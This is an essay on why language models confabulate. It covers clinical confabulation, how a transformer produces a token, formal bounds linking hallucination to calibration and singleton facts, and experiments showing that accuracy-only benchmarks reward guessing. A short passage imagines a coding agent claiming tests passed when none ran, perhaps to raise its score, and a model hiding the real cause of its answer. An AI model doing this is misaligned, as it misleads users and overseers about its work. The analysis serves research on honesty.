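# Confabulation in language models: architectural causes and behavioural fixes

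## What confabulation means and how a language model answers

Confabulation means filling a gap in knowledge or memory with invented content, stated fluently and confidently and without intent to deceive. Neurologists introduced the term for patients who answer questions about their past with events that never happened. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show a similar pattern. They state false facts in the same tone as true ones, and when a user asks why they gave an answer, the reason they give often has little to do with how they produced it. Some researchers attribute this to the transformer, the network design that nearly all these models share, and others to the way companies train and grade the models.

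Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. They requested a day and month only if known, so "I don't know" would have been an acceptable answer. In three attempts in May 2025, the model instead gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Confabulation in patients

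In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on confabulation, Hirstein (2009) traces the technical term to the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke. In the early 1900s they applied it to false memory reports from patients with what is now called Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia caused by thiamine deficiency, usually after years of heavy drinking. Later writers extended it to patients who deny that they are blind or paralysed, and then to healthy people.

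Moscovitch, who calls confabulation "honest lying", prints an interview in *Confabulation* with HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal-lobe damage after a brain haemorrhage. HW said that he had been married for about four months, and then that he had four children, the eldest aged 32. Asked how he had managed that in four months, he said they were adopted. He had in fact been married for over 30 years. Moscovitch calls the four-month marriage a primary confabulation and the adoptions secondary ones, which HW needed to reconcile his first answer with what he still remembered correctly.

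In 1987 Michael Kopelman distinguished two types of confabulation while studying patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. Provoked confabulations are brief wrong answers to direct questions, while spontaneous ones are confident, elaborate and coherent, and occur without a question. In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, Kopelman (2023) describes a man with florid confabulation who entered hospital in the early 2000s believing that the year was 1976. He said that his brother had emigrated, although the brother visited him every week. When asked a test question to which the sensible reply is "I don't know", he answered that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur.

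Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, asked whether spontaneous confabulation is just a more severe form of provoked confabulation. They studied 16 patients with severe amnesia and classed them as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on an invented memory, however grand or detailed their stories were. One woman packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because her little boy needed feeding, though all her children were adults. The study measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong words patients added when recalling a memorised list. Patients with one type did not always have the other. Two of the spontaneous confabulators added no more wrong words than healthy people do, while some patients who never acted on a false memory added many.

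The same experiment also tested the popular idea that confabulators can't leave a gap unfilled. Schnider and colleagues mixed in 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Healthy controls answered 0.8 of them on average, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other amnesic patients 1.1. These differences were not statistically significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, and their scores ranged from 0 to 8, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, nine of the fifteen patients answered none of the fake questions. It is safest to read "filling a gap" in a definition of confabulation as a description of the output rather than an explanation of the motive.

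Patients who added more wrong words also tended to recall more of the right ones, and Schnider and colleagues interpret the errors as a side effect of searching a damaged memory harder. A similar trade-off appears in *The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper that applies Kopelman's types to a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. With its written reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of trivia questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. The paper classes 29% as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. This sorting is somewhat doubtful because it relies on measures of confidence and elaboration, stylistic features that Schnider and colleagues had rejected as arbitrary, and because every answer followed a direct question, including those labelled spontaneous. The shift from refusing to guessing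 doesn't depend on the labels, but 200 answers from one very small model show only that such a shift can happen.

Hirstein proposes a stricter definition than "honest lying". A person confabulates when she makes a claim, believes it and is confident of it, but the thought behind it is ill-grounded, and she does not know this but should. Hirstein deliberately does not require the claim to be false, so a Korsakoff patient who happens to name the right day of the week may still be confabulating. Similarly, if the model had given Kalai's correct birthday on a fourth attempt, it would have been a lucky guess. The belief condition is harder to apply to language models, because nobody has settled whether they believe anything. Poor grounding, confidence and the lack of intent to deceive still apply.

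Hirstein also thinks that most confabulation requires two failures. Memory or perception fails, and then the process that should catch the error fails too. Patients with damage only to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories, often lose memories and freely admit it. So a memory gap alone tends to lead to "I don't know", at least in people.

### Invented reasons

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts the best-known experiment on a patient who had this operation. Researchers showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to his right. His right hand then pointed to a picture of a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow. Asked why, he replied that the claw belonged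 to the chicken and that the shovel was for cleaning its shed. *A little history goes a long way* describes a similar test, in which experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to the right hemisphere only. The patient stood and explained that he needed to stretch.

These explanations could not have been memories of the real cause, because the speaking half of the brain had never received information about it. Healthy people also confabulate, even though the two halves of their brains are connected.

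Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the related answer, here Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the word pairs, but they explained their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

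Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons apply a general theory about what tends to cause what, rather than consulting a record of their own thinking. Their evidence includes an experiment in which 152 students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run*, some with a description of a messy crib and others without it. The description had no detectable effect on the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the passage without the description predicted nearly the same effect as the others reported. Since students could arrive at this answer by guessing, the reports from those who had read the description need not reflect any inside knowledge of their own reactions.

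A correct self-report is weak evidence of genuine recall, since an inference from a good theory will often identify the true cause too. To count as genuine recall, a report must be accurate and also depend causally on the processing it describes.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers might have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. They did not rule out accurate reports from people who were coached or interrupted at the right moment. A recent critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking study has been badly overinterpreted, because the cause of a decision differs from the process of deciding, and because reasoning backwards about a choice is not introspection. This criticism seems fair for human self-knowledge, but it matters less for language models, because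 users usually want to know what caused an output, and the cause is what the shoppers got wrong.

### What models invent

Invented dates and book titles are factual confabulations, which are unsupported claims about the world. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007). The dissertation is from 2001.

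Such an answer would be a lie if the model had the true title available and output another to mislead, and an ordinary mistake if the model had the information it needed and mishandled it. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models went as high as 7. These are mistakes because the word is in the question, so no knowledge is missing. Kalai and colleagues class both invented answers and miscounts as hallucinations, which suits their statistical argument, but the remedies differ. A model that doesn't know a birthday should decline to answer, while one that miscounts Ds should count better.

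Confabulated explanations concern the model's own earlier output. Suppose a model ranks job applicants, favours whoever comes first in the list, and then cites the winner's experience when a user asks for its reasons. If the model has no access to the effect of list position, it is confabulating, as people did in the stocking experiment. If it has that information and conceals it, perhaps because training penalised such admissions, the explanation is closer to a lie. If the explanation draws on the real processing but gets a step wrong, it is a mistake. All three could read the same, and only an experiment on what produced the text can tell them apart.

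Models also report actions they never took. A coding agent, which is a model that runs commands on a computer, might write that all tests passed when its log contains no test run. Hirstein describes patients with a paralysed left arm who say they moved it when the doctor asked them to. The agent's claim is easier to check than the other inventions because the log shows whether the action happened. But the log doesn't show why the agent made a false claim. It may have misread a warning as a pass, which is a mistake, or it may have registered a failed test and reported success to get a better score, which is a lie.

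### How a transformer produces a token

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These vectors then pass through dozens of layers, or more than a hundred in some models.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. Every position computes a query, a key and a value from its current vector. The model compares the query q of the current position with the key kᵢ of that position and each earlier one, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

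wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The output is the sum of the value vectors vᵢ, each multiplied by its weight wᵢ, so the positions whose keys best match the query contribute most. A real layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. The other part of the layer, a feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

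After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Sampling draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and at zero the system takes the most likely token. The system then adds the new token to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next one.

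The system stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them at every step. Recomputing them from the same text would give the same numbers, apart from rounding. Researchers disagree about how much of its earlier reasoning a model can recover from the cache.

In the birthday case, the prompt makes a two-digit number a very likely next token. If the weights hold no strong association between Kalai and a particular date, the probability is spread over many numbers and each attempt draws a different one. DeepSeek-V3's three dates are consistent with this, although Kalai and colleagues do not report the underlying probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero would probably have produced the same wrong date three times, which would look more reliable without being more accurate. The procedure does not require the model to check whether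 it has found a fact before it produces a date. The model generates "I don't know" in the same way as a date, so it gives that answer only when those tokens are probable enough.

### What training changes

Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the layers compute. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a large text collection, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The algorithm minimises the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a piece of training text x. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, and it also learns to follow "was born on" with a date. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that output only "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict the training text very poorly. They also derive a minimum error rate for pretrained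 models from the share of facts that occur only once in the training text.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the same prediction task, but the text now consists of example conversations with good answers written out. From these the model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions, to use a format such as DD-MM, and to decline questions like those declined in the examples. If the examples include very few such cases, the model will rarely decline.

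Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model generates itself. A grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The grader can be a program that checks a sum, or a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The scoring rule strongly affects whether the model learns to guess. If a right date gets one point, while a wrong date and "I don't know" both get zero, guessing has the higher expected score, even when the chance of being right is only 1 in 365. Other scoring rules discourage false answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback has reduced the rate at which models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

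All of these stages alter the weights and leave the procedure for producing a token as it was.

### Reasoning traces between turns

Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it the same way as the answer, one token at a time. Later tokens can attend to the trace, so the model can write down an intermediate result and then build on it. Users often see only a summary of the trace, or none of it.

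Providers differ in whether they keep the trace in the conversation after the answer. A model keeps no running memory of a chat, so for each new message, software assembles the conversation into one sequence. If the software leaves out the old trace, no later token can attend to it. When the user then asks "why did you say that?", the model's input includes the earlier answer but not the trace that led to it.

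OpenAI's documentation mostly describes discarding a model's reasoning. According to *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which covers the older models o3 and o4-mini, the system drops reasoning tokens after each turn and carries over the user's input and the visible output. *Reasoning models*, which mentions GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, gives the same rule for multi-step conversations. But OpenAI also tells developers who manage the conversation themselves to preserve the reasoning by sending back every item of the previous response, including encrypted reasoning. These instructions are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the reasoning matters mainly while the model is still working on a task. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes this approach for OpenAI's open-weight model, with developers keeping the trace across tool calls and dropping it once the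 model has given a final answer.

Anthropic's policy on keeping earlier thinking varies by model. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes earlier thinking being stripped automatically, so the model does not see it in later turns. On newer models with preserved thinking, it stays in context as long as the developer's code sends it back. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each block of thinking is tied to the system prompt, the tools and all the messages before it, and the developer has to return the earlier turns unaltered. An unofficial set of notes, *lit anthropic thinking capabilities*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 as the first models to keep earlier thinking by default. Anthropic presents tying thinking to its conversation as a way to hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's output, which has little to do with self-knowledge.

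According to documentation quoted in a post on Google's developer forum, *Does deleting the "Thinking" block in Google AI Studio*, Gemini has no access to its thinking from previous turns.

A model's explanation of its last answer may therefore be based on its earlier reasoning trace on one service and reconstructed without it on another, and the text doesn't show which. Even a model that can see the trace may explain its answer incorrectly, because the trace may leave out what drove the answer.

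### The two causal questions

Coaching could not have helped the split-brain patient name the snow scene, because the fibres that would have carried the information were gone. The shoppers had intact brains, and Nisbett and Wilson left open that training in introspection might have helped them. The dispute over language models is likewise about which behaviours the transformer architecture makes impossible, whatever values training gives the weights, and which are possible but made unlikely by present training, such as declining to guess a birthday or reporting the real cause of an answer.

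## The view that training and grading cause confabulation

If engineers could train a model that invents birthdays to answer "I don't know" instead, without changing its architecture, then the architecture could hardly be what forces it to invent them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) makes the fullest argument that training and grading cause confabulation. It revises the preprint that opened with Kalai's birthday.

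The argument is that pretraining leads a model to state some false facts even if its training text contains none, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Both claims concern factual confabulation, and the theorems do not apply to invented reasons.

The *Nature* paper gives a new example from November 2025, in which the researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context.

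### "Is this response valid?"

Computer scientists have long studied why programs that sort items into two classes make mistakes. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues illustrate one cause with pet photos. A program given millions of photos labelled "cat" or "dog" learns to tell the animals apart. If the photos are instead labelled with the pets' birthdays, no program can learn to predict the birthdays, because they are essentially random.

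A language model produces text rather than sorting it into valid statements and errors, and in pretraining it never sees a sentence labelled "false". Kalai and colleagues connect the two tasks by turning any language model into a classifier. They divide all the plausible statements on a subject into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text follows a distribution p that contains only valid statements. This assumption favours the model, because real training text contains many mistakes.

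Now set a test. Half of its items come from p and half are errors picked uniformly from E, and the task is to judge whether each item is valid. Let q(x) be the probability that the model generates the statement x. The sorting rule accepts x as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Let err be the probability that the model generates an error, and let err_iiv (for "is it valid") be the share of the test that the rule gets wrong. Theorem 1 states that for any language model,

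err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with dates. The term δ measures calibration in a weak sense. It is defined as δ = |q(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of statements that the rule accepts, and it is the gap between how often the model generates statements from T and how often they occur in the training distribution.

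A simple example is a model that has learned the names of 1,000 people but none of their birthdays. It gives each of the 365,000 pairings of a name and a date the same probability, 1/365,000. This is just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the rule rejects every pairing. The rule therefore misclassifies only the true statements, which makes err_iiv one half. Since T is empty, δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is then at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

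The proof deals separately with statements above and below the threshold. Above it, the rule's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates each error above the threshold with a probability greater than 1/|E|, or more than twice that weight. The model's total probability of generating these errors is therefore at least twice the total weight of the rule's mistakes above the threshold.

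Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are rejections of true statements. True statements make up half of the test, so twice the rate of these mistakes equals the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold. The model's own probability there is at most δ lower than that share. At most |V|/|E| of it can fall on true statements, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

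A calibrated model has to assign some probability to rare statements, and if it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, most of that probability goes to false ones.

Theorem 2 extends the result to prompts. The valid and wrong answers now depend on the question, and |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays this is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" both count as valid.

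### Why pretraining makes δ small

Without δ the theorem would be false, because a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that makes up only a small part of the training text, so its δ is close to one, which cancels the rest of the bound. The argument works only if pretraining keeps δ small.

Pretraining should make δ small. For example, a model might put 70% of its probability on statements above the threshold when only 60% of the training distribution lies there, which gives a δ of 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of all those statements by a factor s slightly below one, and rescaling so that the total is still one, would make the model predict the training text better. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the pretraining loss with respect to s, at s = 1, is equal in size to δ. A model with a δ above zero has therefore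 not reached a minimum of its loss, provided that it can represent this kind of rescaling.

Measurements of real models are broadly consistent with this. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models on open-ended questions in more than 650 evaluations. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. For nearly all pretrained models that answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters, this confidence matched how often the answer was right. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

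Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through preference training. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction loss of pretraining and preference training replaces it. Their measure differs from δ, which uses a single threshold, so the results support a small δ only indirectly. Pretrained models were also poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems before answering.

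A large δ makes a low error rate possible but does not guarantee it. A chatbot can depart from the training text by bluffing with great confidence or by declining whenever it lacks the answer, but only the bluffing misleads users.

### Facts that appear once

Theorem 3 applies the result to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of the other answers. The training data consist of N examples, each with a question and either its correct answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if it appears with its correct answer exactly once in the data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday eight times and the birthdays of two strangers once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three questions are singletons.

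Any learning algorithm then satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| now stands for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration. Then 2/364 is about 0.0055, and the term with N is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.0146. This gives

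err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.18

so the model invents a date at least about 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues round this up in their main text, where a singleton rate of 20% leads to hallucination on at least 20% of birthdays. The corrections matter more with less data. With a million examples the minimum drops to about 8%, and with ten thousand the formula gives a negative number, which rules out nothing.

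The model has seen singleton facts and could memorise them, but they also help estimate how much it has not seen. If we remove a training example at random and its question was a singleton, the remaining data no longer answer that question. The share of singletons therefore approximates the chance that the next question will be one the data do not answer, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* finishes the proof by treating the answers the algorithm never saw as if they were picked at random after training. This is valid because what the algorithm learns cannot depend on those answers. Whatever the model has learned, the sorting rule does no better on them, on average, than a coin toss. It therefore gets half of them wrong on average, and the factor of two in Theorem 2 doubles that half to all of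 them.

The bound is also close to the best possible. The supplement describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in its data. For any other question, it replies "I don't know" at the same rate as in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the example above, this very crude algorithm has an error rate of at most about 20.1%, and no perfectly calibrated learner can get below about 18%.

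The derivation does not mention attention, layers or tokens. Kalai and colleagues point out in their preprint that the analysis does not even require the model to predict one word after another. Theorem 3 applies to any learning algorithm that stays calibrated, so it is not specific to transformers.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination changes with the share of facts that occur only once in the training data. They used bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented records rose from about 0% to about 50%. Fine-tuned transformers also hallucinated more as one-off facts became more common.

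Miao and Kearns then deliberately damaged the calibration by repeating a small part of the training examples, in some cases only 5%. Hallucination fell by up to 40% while accuracy held steady, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The journal's reviewers were Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala, who had proved the original version of the theorem, so this was not a fully independent check. But bigram models need little compute, so other groups could easily repeat the test.

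### Escaping the bound by abstaining

If the model in the birthday example replies "I don't know" to every question that its training data leave unanswered, its error rate is zero. About 20% of examples in the training distribution give a date for one of those questions, but the model never does. This raises δ from zero to about 0.20 and pushes the lower bound below zero. The theorem no longer rules out an error rate of zero, because the model no longer matches the text it learned from. The model may still be well calibrated in the more familiar sense, that its confidence matches how often it is right.

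Pretraining discourages this change, but post-training can make it because it does not have to imitate the original text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained and nothing more. They describe a program with a database of fixed questions and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. This example refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but nobody would want to use such a program. A useful chatbot has to recognise which of an endless range of questions it can't answer, and the theorems do not show that it can.

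Kalai and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes easier for a model to assess whether it can answer a question than to answer it correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Theorem 3 does not cover some confabulations. Authors publicise their books and articles, so the titles tend to appear many times in training text, but models often still invent references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to poor models, since a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database does.

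In other cases the model has learned the fact but fails to use it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that describe a scientist in terms that fit two people, then add a fact that rules one out. Across eight model configurations, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to answer with just a name. The models still made many errors on questions where they had the relevant facts right when asked about them separately. Training such a model to say "I don't know" would do more to hide the problem than to solve it.

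### Why guessing beats abstaining

If post-training can remove invented birthdays, it is puzzling that models still produce them. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Some answer must be correct, so at least one possible guess has an expected score above zero.

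Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini would rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

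Developers often quote only a model's accuracy on SimpleQA, but the test was not meant to be used this way. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced the test, has separate grades for correct, incorrect and "not attempted", and describes an ideal model as one that skips questions it isn't confident about.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, using leaderboards from mid-2025, to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, where a model repairs software and its patch either passes the tests or fails. In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades conversations on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer that contains hallucinations gets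 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error next to its accuracy score. As Kalai and colleagues note, calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always gives a wrong answer and always states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

The count is more than a year old, but there is little sign that benchmarks have changed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeated in September that most benchmarks treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer, but it cited Kalai's group rather than making a new count. In November, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, still called for calibration metrics to become standard in benchmark reports.

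The weakest part of the argument is the claim that benchmarks affect how models behave. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise benchmark scores at every stage, including when they select data and algorithms. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules, which would test it directly. Developers can also resist the pressure to raise these scores, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it has lower accuracy on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

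Post-training may also create overconfidence for reasons that have little to do with leaderboards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* suggests the chat format is one cause. Fine-tuned models are markedly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also make a model shift its confidence to agree with the user. These causes would support the view that training causes confabulation, but changing the benchmarks might not remove them.

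### Stating the penalty in the question

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can then expect a score of c − (1 − c)L from answering. This is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). If t is the confidence above which a model should answer, the matching penalty is

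L = t/(1 − t)

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. If a model is 60% sure of an answer, the expected score for giving it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Equivalently, a test can award 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error. The 60% answer then has an expected score of 0.6, which is less than the 0.75 for "I don't know".

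A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to discourage blind guesses. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so any penalty above 1/364 of a point gives the guess a negative expected score. The size of the penalty matters when the model has partial information about the answer, and the right size for those cases is hard to determine. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

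They propose printing the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, the question does not state the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model that rarely abstains does best if the penalty is low, and one that often abstains does best if it is high. When the question states the penalty, a single model can do best in both cases by adjusting how often it abstains. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues calls this ability behavioural calibration. An auditor can test for it by comparing correct and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

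Kalai and colleagues also want open rubrics in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. Even a good separate hallucination test would be outnumbered by benchmarks that reward guessing.

### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favour a method that reduces hallucination. They ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with default settings. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then compares its answers. If they agree, the system returns the first one, and otherwise it abstains. This should catch cases like the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave.

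In the closed condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the open condition, it also specified how much credit an abstention would earn. The table shows the mean scores Kalai and colleagues report with no penalty for errors (L = 0), which is plain accuracy, and with a one-point penalty (L = 1).

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
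| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models by between 3 and 13 percentage points. A developer who looked only at these scores would drop the check and miss its effect on errors. GPT-5's error rate, which is the difference between its two closed scores, fell from 44% to 14%, so the check removed about 30 wrong answers per hundred questions, along with 7 right ones. The result was less favourable for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones.

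With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. The procedure was different at L = 0, where the question told the model always to make its best guess, so the system picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. Abstaining still lowers accuracy, but a system that is given the scoring rule can abstain when that would raise its expected score and guess otherwise.

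Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. With a penalty of one, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the rule for counting errors. Claude Opus 4.5, which had declined about a third of the questions under ordinary conditions, gained 9 points of accuracy when told to guess. The same instruction evidently overrode GPT-5-mini's earlier caution. The model declined only 1.5% of questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate jumped to 76.7%.

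The models did much worse when the penalty for errors was larger. At penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four unaided models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had replied "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the instructions made it worthwhile to answer only above 75% confidence. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

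Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers does not make it assess its own answers accurately. Kalai and colleagues did not train any model on open rubrics, so their experiment can't show whether such training would help. It does support a narrower claim well, that a different scoring rule would reverse a developer's decision about the check. The check takes three model calls instead of one, and the scores don't account for the extra calls.

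### Questions without a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. The model then needs a default threshold, which open rubrics do not supply. A model could follow every stated threshold perfectly and still answer confidently when unsure if the user states none. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not specify by how much.

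Web search leaves fewer questions open but does not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues note in their preprint that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to turn up a confident answer. Longer answers are harder to score. The theory counts both a biography with one wrong date and an entirely invented biography as errors, though a reader would much prefer the first.

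The scoring also has categories only for correct answers, errors and abstentions, whereas people can say "I would guess", leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the other person meant. Kalai and colleagues admit that numerical confidence can sound absurd in conversation, as in being "1/365 certain" of a birthday. But a vague answer can be both honest and useful. If asked for Kalai's birthday, a model might reply that it is probably in autumn but that it does not know the day. This is true and more helpful than "I don't know", but a grader who counts it as an abstention would give both answers the same score.

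## The view that the transformer architecture causes confabulation

Rewarding abstention only helps if a model can tell which questions it can answer. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a transformer has no way to do this. In their view, the architecture causes confabulation, and better training can hide it but never remove it.

### The structural case

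Ackermann and Emanuilov call the transformer a "coherence engine". They argue that attention relates tokens only to other tokens, so a model learns which words go together but has no access to what the words refer to. They contrast this with Martin Heidegger's account of human understanding, in which a sense of time, practical use and concern rules out many statements in advance.

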